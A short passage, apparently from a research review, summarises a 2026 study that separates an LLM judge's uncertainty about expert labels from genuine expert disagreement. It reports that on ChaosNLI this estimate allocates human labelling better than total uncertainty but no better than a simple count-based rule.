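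A judge can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the disagreement expected among experts from the judge's uncertainty about how they would label an item. More expert labels can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove real disagreement. On ChaosNLI, using the estimated uncertainty about expert labels to choose items for human labelling made better use of the labelling budget than using total uncertainty, but no better use than a simpler rule based on counts.
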